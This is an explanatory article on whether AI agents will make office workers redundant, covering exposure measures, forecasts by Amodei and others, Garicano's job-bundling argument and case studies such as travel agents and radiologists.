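# Will AI agents make white-collar workers redundant? Automated tasks, surviving jobs and the evidence so far

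## How an automated task could lead to a lost job

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work by planning, using software tools and acting on the results. Companies have begun to give agents tasks they used to pay office staff to do, such as processing insurance claims, writing code and answering customers. Economists, AI researchers and technology executives disagree about how this will affect white-collar work, which people do mostly at a desk and with information rather than materials or machinery. Some expect agents to make a large share of office workers redundant within a decade. Others think most of the jobs will change but survive, that the change will take several decades, or that new work will replace whatever disappears.

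### One insurance claim, seven agents

A claims handler at an insurer could paste a policy into a chatbot, ask whether it covers spoiled food and get a usable answer. The handler would still have to look up the weather on the day the food spoiled, check for fraud, work out the payment and enter it in the company's system. An agent can also take over those steps.

The German insurer Allianz has used a system of this kind in Australia since July 2025 to handle claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts off the electricity. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows a typical case, in which a 20-hour power cut in Adelaide ruins food worth 250 Australian dollars and the customer files a claim online. A planner agent starts the process while a second agent monitors data security. A third checks that the policy covers food spoilage in severe weather, a fourth looks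 for a storm that matches the claim, a fifth looks for signs of fraud and a sixth calculates the payout. The seventh reviews the others' work and writes a summary, which a human claims handler reads before deciding whether to pay. The process takes less than five minutes from filing to human review. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, a follow-up from March 2026, puts the overall processing time for claims under 500 dollars at less than a day, down from about seven days. The company deliberately chose an easy type of claim, one that is small and simple and arrives in bulk after every big storm.

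Agents were a minor part of AI use until late 2025. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 400 AI models. They counted tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and classed a response as agentic if it ended with the model calling an outside tool, such as one that queries a database or runs code. The agentic share of tokens rose from 8.5 per cent in September 2025 to 76.8 per cent a year later. Counting tokens somewhat overstates the shift, because an agent request uses about 48,000 tokens, while a request that involves neither agents nor coding uses fewer than 10,000. OpenRouter also handles only about 2 per cent of the world's AI traffic, and coding, which is very different from office work such as handling insurance claims, accounted for about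 a third of the tokens in a 2026 sample. Even so, these limitations are unlikely to account for all of the growth.

### Tasks, jobs and redundancies

Checking whether a policy covers spoiled food is a task, a unit of work with its own output. A job is the set of tasks and responsibilities that an employer hires one person for, and an occupation is a class of similar jobs, such as claims handler. It is automation when an agent checks the policy in place of the handler, and augmentation when agents prepare a summary that a person uses to decide on the payment. The Australian process includes both, and an insurer can change how much of the work is automated. In Allianz's German pet insurance business, software processed 49.7 per cent of claims in 2025 without human involvement.

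Displacement is a fall in the demand for people to do certain work. It can happen through layoffs, but also when an employer doesn't replace people who leave or never advertises a vacancy. Redundancy is narrower and means that someone loses a job because the employer no longer needs a person to do the work. A graduate who finds no trainee posts to apply for may be affected by displacement but has not been made redundant. Company announcements often don't distinguish between the two. In July 2026 the head of Allianz Partners, the group's travel insurance and assistance arm, said that it would cut up to 1,800 jobs because of the growing use of AI, according to Reuters' *Allianz to cut up to 1,800 jobs due to increasing AI use* (2026). (This is a different part of the group from the one that handles spoiled food in Australia.) The figure counts posts, which a company can cut either by dismissing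 people or by not replacing those who leave.

### How researchers score exposure

Most research on the subject starts from exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already used for. In 2026 researchers still relied on scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The paper used O\*NET, a US government database that lists some 19,000 tasks across about 1,000 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, judged whether a large language model could at least halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality. A task scored 1 if the model alone could save that much time, 0.5 if the model would need additional software built around it, and 0 otherwise.

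An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores. Eloundou and colleagues gave the tasks that O\*NET marks as "core" twice the weight of the rest, and later researchers have often weighted by working time instead:

exposure of an occupation = sum over its tasks of (share of working time × task score)

Suppose a claims handler spends 40 per cent of the week reading documents and writing letters (score 1), 30 per cent checking policies and calculating payouts in the insurer's own systems (score 0.5), and 30 per cent inspecting damage and talking to upset customers (score 0). The handler's exposure is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0, or 0.55. This figure is neither the probability that the handler will lose the job nor the share of the job that AI will automate.

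A lot hangs on the half mark. Eloundou and colleagues found that the model alone would speed up about 15 per cent of all tasks enough to count, and that the share rose to between 47 and 56 per cent once they included software that somebody could build on top of it. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, tested what happens if that second group of tasks gets more credit or less. Using the 2023 GPT-4 ratings, they counted the Americans who work in occupations with exposure above 0.5:

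| Credit for tasks that need extra software | Workers in occupations above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million |
| Half (the usual choice) | 36.2 million |
| Full | 74.1 million |

Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle which row is right, because the answer depends on how much a system that hasn't been built should count today. This matters for agents. Spoiled-food claims are the kind of work that gets half credit, since a model can do little with them until someone connects it to the policy records.

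The ratings also go out of date. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models score the tasks again for a 2026 agent that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. They gave the models recent news and research to judge from. In the version of their index that they also fitted to records of real use, paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, reversing the order of the two occupations. All of this describes American work, and Mouchel and colleagues caution that nobody has established whether their index applies in other countries.

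### What AI could do and what people use it for

These scores are theoretical because they concern what AI could speed up. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a measure called observed exposure, built from records of how people use Claude. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues gave it a score of at least 0.5 and it appears often enough in work-related use, with a minimum of 100 observations. It gets full weight where Claude does the whole task and half weight where Claude helps a person do it. The researchers then average the tasks, weighted by working time, as before.

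Theoretical exposure is much higher than observed exposure. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical figure is 94 per cent and the observed figure is 33 per cent. In office and administrative work, the theoretical figure is 90 per cent, while data entry keyers, who are among the most exposed workers on the observed measure, reach 67 per cent on that measure. Massenkoff and McCrory attribute the gap to the models' limits and to slow adoption, which they link to legal constraints, missing software and the need for human checks. For example, authorising prescription refills has a theoretical score of 1, yet they found no sign of anyone using Claude for it.

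Both figures are somewhat uncertain. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also starts from the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, but it takes a plain average over tasks and occupations and gets 0.741 for computer and mathematical work, well below 94 per cent. The observed figure of 33 per cent is more likely to be too low than too high, and is best read as a floor. It doesn't count, for example, a lawyer's use of a specialist legal product instead of Claude. The records behind it date from August and November 2025, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), so they miss most of the shift towards agents. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 of its users in spring 2026, they said that AI could do a larger share of their tasks than observed exposure suggests for their occupations, though a smaller share than the theoretical scores imply. However,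 the respondents were regular users, and some 30 per cent of them worked in computing or mathematics, against 4 per cent of the American workforce.

Even with better measurement, neither number would be a forecast of job loss. The 2023 scores measure time saved, and Eloundou and colleagues did not distinguish between time that lets a worker do more and time that lets the employer do without the worker. Observed exposure gives more weight to automated use, but a record of Claude finishing a task doesn't show what the employer did next. Cost matters too, and robots are an extreme case. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that they can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but compete with human labour on price for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. An average also hides how the remaining tasks fit together, so the economist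 Joshua Gans treats exposure as a guide to where to look. His *The Last Ten Per Cent* lists six further questions to ask before forecasting anything.

Predictions of job losses have been wrong before. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a prominent estimate that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had continued to grow at a healthy rate.

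### From the task to the redundancy

Four things have to happen before automated tasks add up to widespread redundancy.

The agent has to do the work reliably. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) notes that a model can be right 99 per cent of the time and still need a person to check everything it produces. This checking reduces the saving. Allianz still has a person decide on every spoiled-food payout.

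Next, the firm has to reorganise so that it needs fewer people. If an agent saves each of forty handlers an hour a day, the total equals five full-time posts, but all forty still have work to do. The firm has to regroup the files, change who signs off on what, and decide to cut posts instead of using the time for something else. Allianz, for example, describes its Australian system as a way to free staff for complicated claims.

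For jobs to be lost, output must also grow too little to keep everyone busy. If agents remove a share *s* of the labour in each unit of output, and output grows by a share *g*, the firm needs (1 − *s*) × (1 + *g*) times as many people as before. If agents remove half the labour, output must double to save every job, but if they remove a fifth, growth of a quarter is enough. Cheaper software or legal advice may well attract customers who used to go without, whereas cheaper claims handling will not increase the number of refrigerators that fail and lead to claims.

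Finally, the people the firm lets go must be unable to find comparable work. The first three steps are enough for a particular person to lose a job, but many such losses cause lasting harm across the workforce only if the fourth step also happens.

The steps are not independent, so multiplying a separate probability for each one could make the bad outcome look less likely than it is. An agent that needs no checking also makes reorganisation easier, and it may be able to do some of the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into.

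Four positions in the debate differ mainly over which of these steps is in doubt. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes three of them. The "alarmed", who include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, dispute none of the steps and think all four could happen within roughly a decade. The "patient", such as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, doubt that the first step is close and expect the second to take decades, because organisations change slowly. The "excited", who include the investor Marc Andreessen and, with more conditions, the economist David Autor, dispute the third and fourth steps because they expect cheaper output and new businesses to create more work than AI removes. Gans sets out a fourth position, which is that the second step need not follow from the first. A job is more than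 a list of tasks, so when some tasks go, the rest can expand or become more valuable, and the firm may need as many people as before.

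## The case that agents will soon make many office workers redundant

The people Tawil calls the "alarmed" have made some of the best-known forecasts about AI and office work. Journalists often quote these forecasts together, although some are about tasks and others about jobs, and their deadlines are years apart.

### What the forecasters predicted

Dario Amodei made the most famous forecast about jobs. In May 2025 he warned in an interview with Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent in the next one to five years (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025). That window runs from May 2026 to May 2030.

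Amodei's later wording is looser. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he recalled predicting that AI could "displace" half of these jobs, and elsewhere in the essay he called the same half "disrupted". This is a weaker claim than wiping jobs out, because employers can displace workers by leaving vacancies unfilled, and a disrupted job may survive with different duties. The deadline has also moved back, since he gave the same range of one to five years on Fox News after the essay appeared, according to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he wrote of a "decent possibility" that AI causes "significant enduring job loss", but gave no figure or date.

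Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants and project managers, within 12 to 18 months. The 18 months end in August 2027. Because his forecast is about tasks, it could come true without any lawyers losing their jobs. Silicon Continent, an economics newsletter, accuses Amodei of confusing tasks with jobs.

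Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, made a more sweeping prediction that extends well beyond office work. If companies succeed in building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at practically any intellectual task, he thinks it possible that "labor itself becomes optional for the economy", as quoted by Tawil. Korinek set no date, but the investor Vinod Khosla predicted in 2025 that AI would replace 80 per cent of jobs by 2030, according to Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article.

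Amodei, Suleyman and Khosla all have a commercial interest in AI, and Korinek was about to take leave from his university to join Anthropic when the article appeared. Critics have accused Amodei of hyping his product. He replies that they should ask what happens if the warnings are right. He has also floated a tax of perhaps 3 per cent on AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, which suggests that he is not simply marketing. The forecasts may still be wrong, but the argument behind them is worth considering whoever makes it. Tawil divides it into three premises.

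### Premise 1: agents will be able to do most office tasks

Those who make this case expect AI systems to be able to complete the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions within a decade. Their usual reasons are that companies keep adding computing power, finding better ways to train models and connecting them to more tools. Recent models also do well on tests based on professional work, and AI may speed up its own development by doing AI research.

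The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, went much further. It reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

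These forecasts, including the one for the Automated Coder, are about what AI will be able to do, not about layoffs. A company may prefer AI to its engineers if it can have only one of them, but in practice it can have both. The main evidence for the November dates is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one laboratory, where the work is very different from that of an insurer's claims department. If the dates are right, however, the first premise will come true with more than two years of Amodei's original window left.

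The Harvard economist Jason Furman has made an estimate for work closer to ordinary office work. He chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, which analyses policy for the American president, from mid-2013 to early 2017, when it had roughly 35 staff. He thinks about 10 people with AI could now handle much of its analytical work, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In October 2026 he said that if he had to choose between 20 staff and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". The following month, in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) defended the view but regretted the provocative example.

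Furman knows the work, but he was judging what AI can do, not proposing a staffing plan. He considers meetings, testimony and persuading people much harder to automate than analysis and writing. But AI's writing also has limits. Furman gave his own system a short prompt, and it produced a 65-page economics paper in about six hours, which he judged too weak for a mid-level journal.

Many of Furman's former colleagues disagreed with him. Irwin (2026), in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, gathered some of their replies, and EconoTimes summarises three. Jared Bernstein, a later chairman of the council, stressed the human skill of reading the room, a point Furman largely concedes by making an exception for meetings. Claudia Sahm, formerly of the Federal Reserve, asked where senior economists would come from if the junior posts disappeared. That is a reason to regret losing those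 posts, but employers may cut them anyway. Casey Mulligan's reply most damages the case for redundancy, because he had built AI tools in two federal offices and said they helped increase demand for economists.

### Premise 2: employers will prefer agents to people

For many tasks an agent costs less than a person. It can also work at any hour and isn't unionized, and the employer pays no health insurance or payroll tax for it. Tawil notes that the incentive to replace people is very strong in fields like law, where top professionals often bill more than $1,000 an hour. People would still direct the agents and check their output for some time, especially where mistakes are expensive. But a law firm could keep its partners and hire far fewer graduates.

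Axios expects employers to stop creating posts and replacing leavers first, and to replace existing staff with agents only later. It already asked its managers to explain why AI would not be doing a job before it approved a new post. If other employers act in this order, much of Amodei's forecast could come true with few redundancies. Entry-level staff tend to be promoted or leave within a few years, so a company that stops recruiting can empty these posts without dismissing anyone.

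Competition may force firms to cut staff even if their managers would rather keep everyone and use agents to do more. Suppose a job costs an accounting firm 100 dollars, with 70 going to staff and 30 to everything else. A new firm built around agents needs half the staff for the same work and pays 5 dollars for AI, so its costs are 35 + 5 + 30, or 70 dollars. It can charge 85 dollars and still make a good profit, while the older firm would lose money at that price. The older firm then has to cut staff too or lose customers, and if enough customers leave, its employees lose their jobs even though it never automated anything.

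Amodei points to new firms of this kind to answer the objection that large companies adopt technology slowly. He accepts that adoption will take years in some places, but he expects start-ups to sell established companies help with using AI, and to take those companies' customers if that fails. Large employers could then give way to firms that need much less labour. In his June essay, Amodei adds that teams of a few people already build businesses with hundreds of millions in revenue, though he gives no examples there.

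This is probably the best part of the case, because it doesn't depend on the managers of existing firms wanting to replace anyone. It works better in some industries than in others. A start-up can sell software within weeks, whereas an insurer needs a licence, capital and customers who trust it to pay. Competition also passes savings on to customers, who may then buy more. In the accounting example, this is unlikely to save all the jobs, because even if competition cut the price by 30 per cent, to 70 dollars, customers would have to buy twice as much accounting.

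### Premise 3: new jobs will not make up for the losses

Earlier machines also took over much of people's work, and employment recovered. Amodei uses farming to explain the usual pattern. Better ploughs sped up part of the job, then threshing machines and seed drills took over whole steps, and farmers did more of the rest. Even when machines do 90 per cent of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 per cent. Eventually tractors and combine harvesters did nearly everything and farm employment collapsed, but people moved to factories and later to offices. About 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, compared with a low single-digit percentage now.

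Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course, for four reasons.

- **Speed.** In two years, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or almost all the code of some engineers. Workers and labour markets can't adjust that fast.
- **Breadth.** Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so someone who lost a job in one field could once move to another. AI affects all of them together. It will also be good at many of the new jobs that appear, whereas a combine harvester could not follow farm workers into the factory.
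- **Ability.** AI seems to be climbing from the level of weak workers to that of strong ones. Amodei fears that it will displace people of lower intellectual ability, who can't solve the problem by retraining, and leave them unemployed or on very low wages.
- **Filling gaps.** If a machine makes widgets but somebody has to load the material, and loading takes 1 per cent of the old effort, the same workers can turn out 100 times as many widgets. AI developers, however, look for such gaps after every release and train the next model to close them.

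Amodei concedes that speed alone would only make the transition more painful. His case for lasting job losses depends mostly on the breadth of AI's abilities and on developers closing the gaps in them. His argument that AI is climbing a ladder of ability is the weakest, because models can be excellent at difficult problems and poor at some that people find easy. The argument about gaps assumes that what is missing is a skill, but some work also requires things that training can't provide, such as a licence to practise law.

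Amodei doubts that physical work will be a refuge for long, because he expects AI to speed up the development of robots. He is less certain about jobs in which customers want a human being, but points out that many people already find AI more patient than a therapist. Economists can also appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one should concentrate on whatever it does best by the widest margin. Amodei replies that if an AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, the trade may not be worth even a tiny transaction cost, and that wages could be very low where trade continues. The principle also assumes that the better party has limited time, but a company that can cheaply run one more agent has little reason to leave the task to a person.

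Some workers displaced by machines in the past did not recover. Tawil cites the hand-weavers of the early nineteenth century, whose wages and employment fell sharply as the mechanised loom spread. He also describes four checkout machines replacing four cashiers, with one employee to oversee them. Output per worker rises, but shoppers don't buy four times as many groceries.

At an event in May 2026 with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, Amodei said that when AI automates 90 per cent of a job, the other 10 per cent expands until it is all that people do and they become ten times as productive. The January essay had already used the same arithmetic to describe a middle stage in the mechanisation of farming, before machines took over the rest of the work, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, presents it as a new and more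 comfortable theory. Amodei also warned at the event that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption".

### How far economists have moved

For years most economists were sceptical of such forecasts. By April 2026, according to the article in the Oman Observer, most still saw little evidence that AI was disrupting the job market, but they had started to take the possibility seriously. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that works through a question step by step. Others changed theirs about a year later, when they tried agents. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, realised that she no longer needed to hire students and recent graduates for basic research.

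Officials have become more worried too. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, warned in a February speech (Federal Reserve, 2026) that AI "may deeply disrupt labor markets" in the short term, though he expected the long-run effects to be profoundly positive. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Benjamin Guggenheim reported for WP Intelligence that the signatories include Furman, Joseph Stiglitz and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke.

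The statement is about what could happen, and economists were more cautious when asked for probabilities. In a survey by Ezra Karger and others, they gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 per cent chance, according to the economics blog Money and Banking. The survey defined rapid progress strictly, requiring AI to do the work as cheaply and dependably as a person. If progress was that fast, the economists expected millions of jobs to disappear. People in the AI industry gave broadly similar answers about the economy, which suggests that Amodei's forecast is bold even for his own field. But the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, before most of the growth in the use of agents, so the 14 per cent figure may already be out of date.

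### The forecasts and the record so far

In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an essay on X about why AI had not yet significantly affected the American labour market. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. McCrory found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained...*). He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

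McCrory's explanation is that AI still works best alongside people who know the job. Models improve fast but "remain stubbornly jagged", and Claude doesn't handle every task in any occupation in the O\*NET database. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a summary of the essay, cites Anthropic data showing that users with more expertise in a field succeed more often and recover better when Claude makes a mistake. The data also show that people who have used Claude for six months get better results than newcomers, which McCrory argues wouldn't happen if the AI were good enough on its own.

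The evidence about expertise is fairly persuasive. The six-month comparison is weaker, because people who found Claude useless may have already stopped using it. Employers can also cut jobs long before agents do every task, by regrouping the tasks that remain.

McCrory concedes that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs has softened, although it is hard to separate AI's effect from those of the post-pandemic slowdown and tighter monetary policy. He also mentions official projections of slower growth until 2034 in occupations such as data entry and customer support. These projections are weak evidence, since the report he co-wrote for Anthropic in March found that past ones were little better than extending existing trends.

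As Lichtenberg argues, McCrory's figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is already replacing workers wholesale. But in January Amodei had agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, and his forecast runs until May 2030. The fastest version of that forecast has failed, because unemployment came nowhere near 10 per cent within a year. In 2025 Axios reported a consensus that the shift to agents would come gradually and then suddenly, "perhaps next year". Agents spread quickly in 2026, but mass unemployment did not follow.

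If McCrory is right about the year to July 2027, unemployment would have to climb from around 4 per cent to at least 10 per cent in the following 34 months for Amodei's forecast to come true. Such a rise is possible, since the American rate went from 5 to 10 per cent between December 2007 and October 2009, but that took a financial crisis. McCrory allows for a sudden change if AI begins to automate innovation, although he thinks a few essential tasks that resist automation could limit the pace. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be capable of automating innovation in 2027, and if it is right, the steady figures of 2026 will be a poor guide to the rest of Amodei's forecast period.

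## The case that jobs outlast the tasks that are automated

Several economists dispute the assumption behind forecasts of mass redundancy, that an employer can do without a worker once agents can do most of the tasks in the job. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics has made the case against it in the most detail, in his newsletter Silicon Continent and in work with Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. He argues that employers hire people for whole jobs, and that taking one task out of a job can cost more than it saves.

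### Two ways to use the same AI

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The employer can keep the job whole and let AI help the worker with that task, or have AI do it alone and pay a person only for the other one. The choice depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks. Separating them can mean that someone has to read what the AI did, ask the customer the same questions again or correct mistakes made when the work changes hands.

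The paper's model also covers demand for the product and how workers share in the revenue, but a simpler sketch is enough to show the central comparison. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *a* the hours per case that a worker with AI help still spends on the first task, *b* the hours the second task takes, *m* the cost of the AI and *c* the cost of separation:

cost with the job kept whole = *w* × (*a* + *b*) + *m*

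cost with the job split = *w* × *b* + *m* + *c*

Splitting the job is cheaper only if *c* is less than *w* × *a*, the wages for the time the worker would still have spent on the first task.

Suppose an adviser earns $40 an hour and spends half an hour per case reading the file and half an hour talking to the customer. The AI costs $1 per case, and with its help the reading takes the adviser 12 minutes. If the job is split, so that the AI reads the file and the adviser talks to the customer, the adviser needs an extra 3 minutes ($2) in an easy case and 18 minutes ($12) in a hard one to catch up on what the AI did.

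| Arrangement | Cost per case | Adviser's time per case |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $40 | 60 minutes |
| Job kept whole, AI helps | $29 | 42 minutes |
| Job split, separation costs $2 | $23 | 33 minutes |
| Job split, separation costs $12 | $33 | 48 minutes |

If separating the two tasks costs 2 dollars, the employer splits the job. Garicano and colleagues call such a job a weak bundle. If separating them costs 12 dollars, the employer is better off leaving both tasks with the adviser, and the job is a strong bundle. A worker in a strong bundle still sells the complete service and keeps more of the revenue.

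A strong bundle keeps a person in the job, but it doesn't determine how many people the employer needs. In the example, even if the job stays whole, each case takes 42 minutes instead of 60. The employer therefore needs 30 per cent fewer advisers for the same number of cases, and would have to handle about 43 per cent more cases to keep them all busy. Demand also matters in weakly bundled jobs, where Garicano and colleagues find that automation replaces workers only once demand is inelastic enough that a lower price no longer attracts many more sales. Until then, there can be plenty of work even in these jobs, as the economics blog Noahpinion points out in *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*.

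Splitting a job can also reduce pay. More people can talk to customers than can both talk to customers and assess a file, so the narrower job will attract more applicants. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026) summarises a July 2026 talk in which Garicano called unbundling, rather than automation, the real threat to workers. If coordination becomes cheap, he expects only shells of jobs to remain and many people to compete for them.

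### What makes a task costly to separate

Garicano lists unpredictable demand as one of three traits that strengthen a bundle. A company can send easy requests to AI and difficult ones to staff only if it knows what each customer will need, and a call about a minor bug may turn out to concern a serious problem with the customer's account. Yanhui Wu spent time at a leading customer service firm in Hangzhou, China, which for two years had used an AI model built for its field. Silicon Continent reports that the firm still needed people to notice what customers leave unsaid and to avoid the kind of conversation that ends up on social media. A senior manager said that separating this work from the routine work would require frequent switching between AI and people, and that "the coordination cost would be too high".

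This is useful evidence because the firm had actually used the technology, but it is only one firm, and Garicano doesn't say how many people worked there before and after. The company may have needed human agents on every shift while employing far fewer of them.

It is also hard to predict which tasks the next AI model will do badly, so Noahpinion expects companies to hire more generalists. The blog compares them to Japan's "salarymen", whom companies used to move between departments such as personnel and accounting. That would make office jobs broader, but the blog offers this as a guess about the near future and doesn't rule out that AI will eventually replace all jobs.

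A bundle is also stronger when doing one task makes a person better at another. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient and read the clinical record will interpret a scan better than one who sees only the image. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes the code and the programmer debugs it as quickly as their own, the work takes four hours. If they are a quarter less productive with unfamiliar code, it takes five hours and 20 minutes, and if they are half as productive, it still takes eight hours and AI saves no time.

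The working paper *Workflows and Automation*, published by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, applies this reasoning to a cluster of related tasks. Automating the first few has little or no effect on output, because people keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks has a much larger effect, because using the automation fully is then worthwhile. So where workers learn from doing their tasks, one would expect a long period without visible change even if a large change is coming.

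The last of Garicano's three traits is that it can be hard to tell who was responsible for a result. He takes this from the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who studied teams whose members produce something jointly. If AI drafts a report, a person signs it and the report is wrong, the client will want to know who is to blame. Leaving the whole report to one person makes that clear. This seems the weakest of the three reasons not to split a job, because a company can record every step an AI agent takes, which it can't do with two colleagues who share a draft.

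Automation can also make the rest of a job more valuable. Gans and Avi Goldfarb start from Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which one badly done task reduces the value of everything else. Suppose a job has two tasks, its value is the quality of one multiplied by the quality of the other, and the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it. Someone who divides the day evenly produces 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If a machine does the first task only as well as the person did, and the person spends all day on the second, the value doubles to 0.5 × 1, or 0.5.

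Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. They conclude from it that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that the usual exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026). But the mechanism works only if customers will pay for better work. A lawyer who spends twice as long on strategy may win more cases, but a clerk who spends twice as long calculating a refund adds little value.

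### Travel agents, accountants and radiologists

Garicano's clearest example of a weak bundle is the American travel agent. Searching for flights, comparing hotels and issuing tickets were easy to separate from the rest of the job, and online booking took them over. Employment of travel agents is now more than 60 per cent below its peak in the dot-com years. The agents who stayed moved to selling more expensive trips and began charging for planning. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025.

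Garicano concludes that the remaining agents earn more than before because the machine left them the strong part of the job. A reader of Silicon Continent objected that average pay would also rise if the lowest-paid agents had left. If five agents earn 700 dollars a week and five earn 1,000, the average is 850, and it rises to 1,000 when the first five lose their jobs, though nobody gets a raise. Both explanations fit the earnings figures. Either way, well over half the jobs disappeared, so an occupation can survive the automation of some of its tasks and still lose most of its workers.

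Accountants have done better than Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected in 2013, when they estimated a 94 per cent chance that machines would take over the work of accountants and auditors. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts 1.6 million accountants and auditors, with median pay of 81,680 dollars, and projects growth of 5 per cent through 2034. It expects the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6 per cent over the same decade. Garicano attributes the difference to how easily each job's tasks can be separated. A clerk records transactions and reconciles ledgers, which software can do as separate tasks. An accountant applies tax law to a particular client, signs an audit that banks and regulators rely on, and is legally liable if it is wrong.

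The comparison is helpful because both groups work with the same accounts and differ mainly in how their tasks fit together. But the projections for both are weak evidence, as official projections generally are. The 94 per cent estimate was a poor guide to the following decade, but companies had no agents for most of the years since 2013, so we can't infer from that record how accountants will fare when an agent can prepare most of an audit.

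Radiologists are the most popular example. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned in 2016 that AI would displace them. Ten years later, radiology is one of the best-paid medical specialties and is hiring at record levels, according to Markus' Academy. Besides reading images, radiologists talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide difficult cases. In *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, Serôdio accepts that AI may be better than radiologists at classifying images, but argues that separating this task from the rest of the job costs more than leaving it with the radiologist.

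Hinton's forecast was wrong about the timing. But bundling may not be the reason radiologists kept their jobs, since growing demand for scans and the rules on who may practise medicine could also have kept them in work. The example also may not apply to offices, where many workers never meet the people they serve.

Garicano also classified the jobs in all three examples after their fate was known. Unless somebody measures the cost of separating the tasks in advance, it is easy to call a bundle strong just because the job survived. In his July talk Garicano said that good research on which bundles will survive is lacking, but he offered rough proportions. He estimated that jobs made up of clean tasks that are easy to check are a few per cent of the total, that most careers belong to a "messy middle" and that a double-digit share depends on authority and relationships. Coy's *May Your Job Be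 Messy* gives the nurse and the store manager as examples of the middle group and the entrepreneur as an example of the last. If the first group is that small, Amodei's forecast is far too high, but the proportions are only Garicano's judgement.

Some data come from freelancing, where clients already order work in separate pieces. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared ChatGPT conversations with job postings on the freelance platform Upwork. Blog posts and product descriptions are easy to order separately and easy to get from a chatbot. Postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall between the first halves of 2023 and 2025. Postings for video and animation, which people use ChatGPT for less often, grew by about a third relative to the marketplace. In 43 of 63 categories of work, the share of postings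 fell where ChatGPT use was heavy or rose where it was light. The other 20 showed the opposite.

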